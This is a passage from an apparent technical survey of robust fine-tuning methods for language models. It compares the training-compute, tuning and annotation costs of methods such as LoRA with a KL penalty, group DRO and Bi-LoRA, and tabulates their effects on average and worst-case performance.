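With LoRA, a KL penalty increases the compute for each training step by about half. The frozen weights need no gradients, so a step without the penalty takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and the penalty adds one more. But the penalty doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory, because the developer can switch off the added matrices to recover the original model.

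A method can take longer than standard fine-tuning even if it needs no extra forward or backward passes. Adding random noise to all the weights needs only one of each per step, but in timings by Liu and colleagues it took 38% longer than ordinary LoRA on Llama 3.1-8B. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), an epoch of group DRO was only slightly slower than a standard one, but the whole run took longer because standard training usually converged well before the 300 epochs allotted to group DRO.

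Tuning can add more training time than the slowdown in each run. Liu and colleagues considered five learning rates for LoRA and six radii for the sharpness-aware methods, so trying every pairing takes 30 runs instead of 5. At the measured speeds, LoRA-SAM would need as much time as 65 ordinary runs and Bi-LoRA as much as 33. Using a default radius avoids most of that extra time. In mathematics, Bi-LoRA scored between 58.8 and 60.7 with four radii from 0.01 to 0.2, compared with 58.2 for LoRA. Weight interpolation takes the least compute to tune because it needs only one training run.

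Annotation time has to be counted separately. If an annotator takes 30 seconds to assign an example to a group, labelling 10,000 examples takes about 83 hours. Labelling only a validation set of 1,000 takes about 8 hours, which is one reason to prefer methods that infer the groups in the training data. Almost all the overheads in the table apply only during training, since the fine-tuned model runs at its normal speed afterwards.

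### Changes in average and worst-case performance

Liu and colleagues used LoRA and Bi-LoRA to train a small model, T5-base, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They then moved all its weights a distance of 1 in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The score fell from 60.6 to 44.4 after LoRA training and from 61.1 to 49.0 after Bi-LoRA training.

Changes are in points relative to standard fine-tuning unless the table states otherwise. The models and tests differ between rows, so the figures show the direction and rough size of each effect but cannot be used to rank the methods.

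| Method | Failure targeted | Change in average performance | Change in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, toxic comments | Unlabelled weak groups | −2.9 | −0.7 on the worst group, within noise |
| CVaR with trimming, toxic comments | Weak groups in data with errors | −1.5 | +3.4 on the worst group |
| Group DRO with early stopping, sentence pairs | Known weak groups | −1.4 | +11.7 on the worst group |
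| *STaR-DRO*, clinical messages | Groups that stay hard | +1.1 | No worst-group F1 score |
| CTC-DRO, speech | Weak languages | Fewer errors in 13 of 14 settings | Fewer errors in all 14 |
| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | New wordings | +0.1 to +1.4 | +0.6 to +4.0 on the worst wording, within noise |
| One template per batch, Llama3.2-1B | New wordings | +5.5 | +15.3 on the worst template |
| One template per batch, Llama3.1-8B | New wordings | +0.6 | −2.6 on the worst template |
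| Bi-LoRA, grammar | Changes to the weights | +0.5 | +4.6 after a harmful change |
| The $-p$ loss | Wrong or noisy answers | +13.8 in mathematics, −35.2 on letter puzzles | No worst-group score |
| Proximal SFT | Loss of earlier abilities | About −1 on the trained task | +3.4 to +8.8 on other abilities, on average |
| Spectral truncation | Shortcuts | At most −2 | Gap between examples with and without the shortcut 23–68% smaller |

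Group DRO and varied templates produced their large gains where the developer had supplied the relevant groups or wordings, whereas CVaR had to find the weak groups from losses alone. The two Llama models gave opposite results, so a gain on a small model may not hold for a larger one. Li and colleagues found that the $-p$ loss improved or worsened results depending on how well the model already knew the task.
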